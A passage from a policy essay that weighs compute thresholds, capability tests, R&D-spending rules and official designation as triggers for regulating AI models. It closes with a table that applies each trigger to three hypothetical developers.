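A law requiring tests of every model would double the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run but barely affect a frontier laboratory. EconoTimes reported David Sacks's warning that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would burden smaller companies. That concern applies much more strongly to a rule with no threshold.

Caputo adds that while progress came from scaling, officials could track developers through the scarce resources they used and roughly forecast what their models would be able to do. Capability tests allow neither, because they happen after the money is spent and only where someone agrees to run them.

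Lopes Maldonado answers that the threshold numbers have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. But arbitrariness alone is a weak objection to a filter, since any cutoff would exclude some cases that resemble the ones it includes. Her stronger objection is that models with identical abilities get different treatment, and this becomes a bigger problem as dangerous models need less compute to train.

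The defence weakens if 6 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, because a 10^25 floor would then exempt its developer too. With a floor of 5 × 10^23, tests would add about a fifth to the cost of the smallest runs covered. That might be reasonable if the tests could be trusted and developers complied, but a group working in secret would not run them.

A legislature can combine several triggers so that meeting any one is enough. It could keep a FLOP threshold for automatic notification, cover every model from companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and let officials designate other models based on test results. The spending rule would cover large developers' models that fall below the FLOP threshold, and it would add little cost because those companies already have compliance staff. Designation would cover some models that the other two rules miss, but only after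 someone found them.

### The triggers in three cases

The table applies each trigger to three developers. The first is a large company that trained a frontier-level model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second is a group of ten people who trained a brain-like system with 6 × 10^23 FLOP on rented chips and told nobody. The third used 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune a downloadable model, itself trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, on a stronger model's answers, and posted the result online. The last column shows whether the trigger requires someone outside to already know about the developer. A rule that developers apply to themselves doesn't strictly need outside knowledge, but it depends on their honesty.

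| Trigger | Large company, efficient method | Small unknown group | Derived open-weight model | Must someone already know the developer exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed | No: developers count for themselves, and cloud companies can see large runs |
| Test of dangerous abilities | Caught, if the tests draw out what the model can do | Missed unless the group tests and reports itself | Caught once someone downloads and tests it | Yes, except that anyone can test a published model |
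| Pretraining loss | Caught if the gain came in pretraining, missed if it came from reinforcement learning | Missed: no pretraining on text to measure | Missed: fine-tuning doesn't change the original model's loss | Yes, unless the original model is public |
| Company research spending above $1 billion | Caught, with all its other models | Missed | Missed unless a large company made it | No: a company that size is hard to hide |
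| A tenth of the largest training run | Missed | Missed | Missed | No, but the regulator must know the largest run |
| Ability equal to the most advanced models | Caught | Covered in law, missed in practice | Usually missed, because it trails the frontier | Yes, unless the developer reports itself |
| Designation by officials | Caught once officials suspect it | Missed | Possible, but copies stay in circulation | Yes, or at least know of the model |
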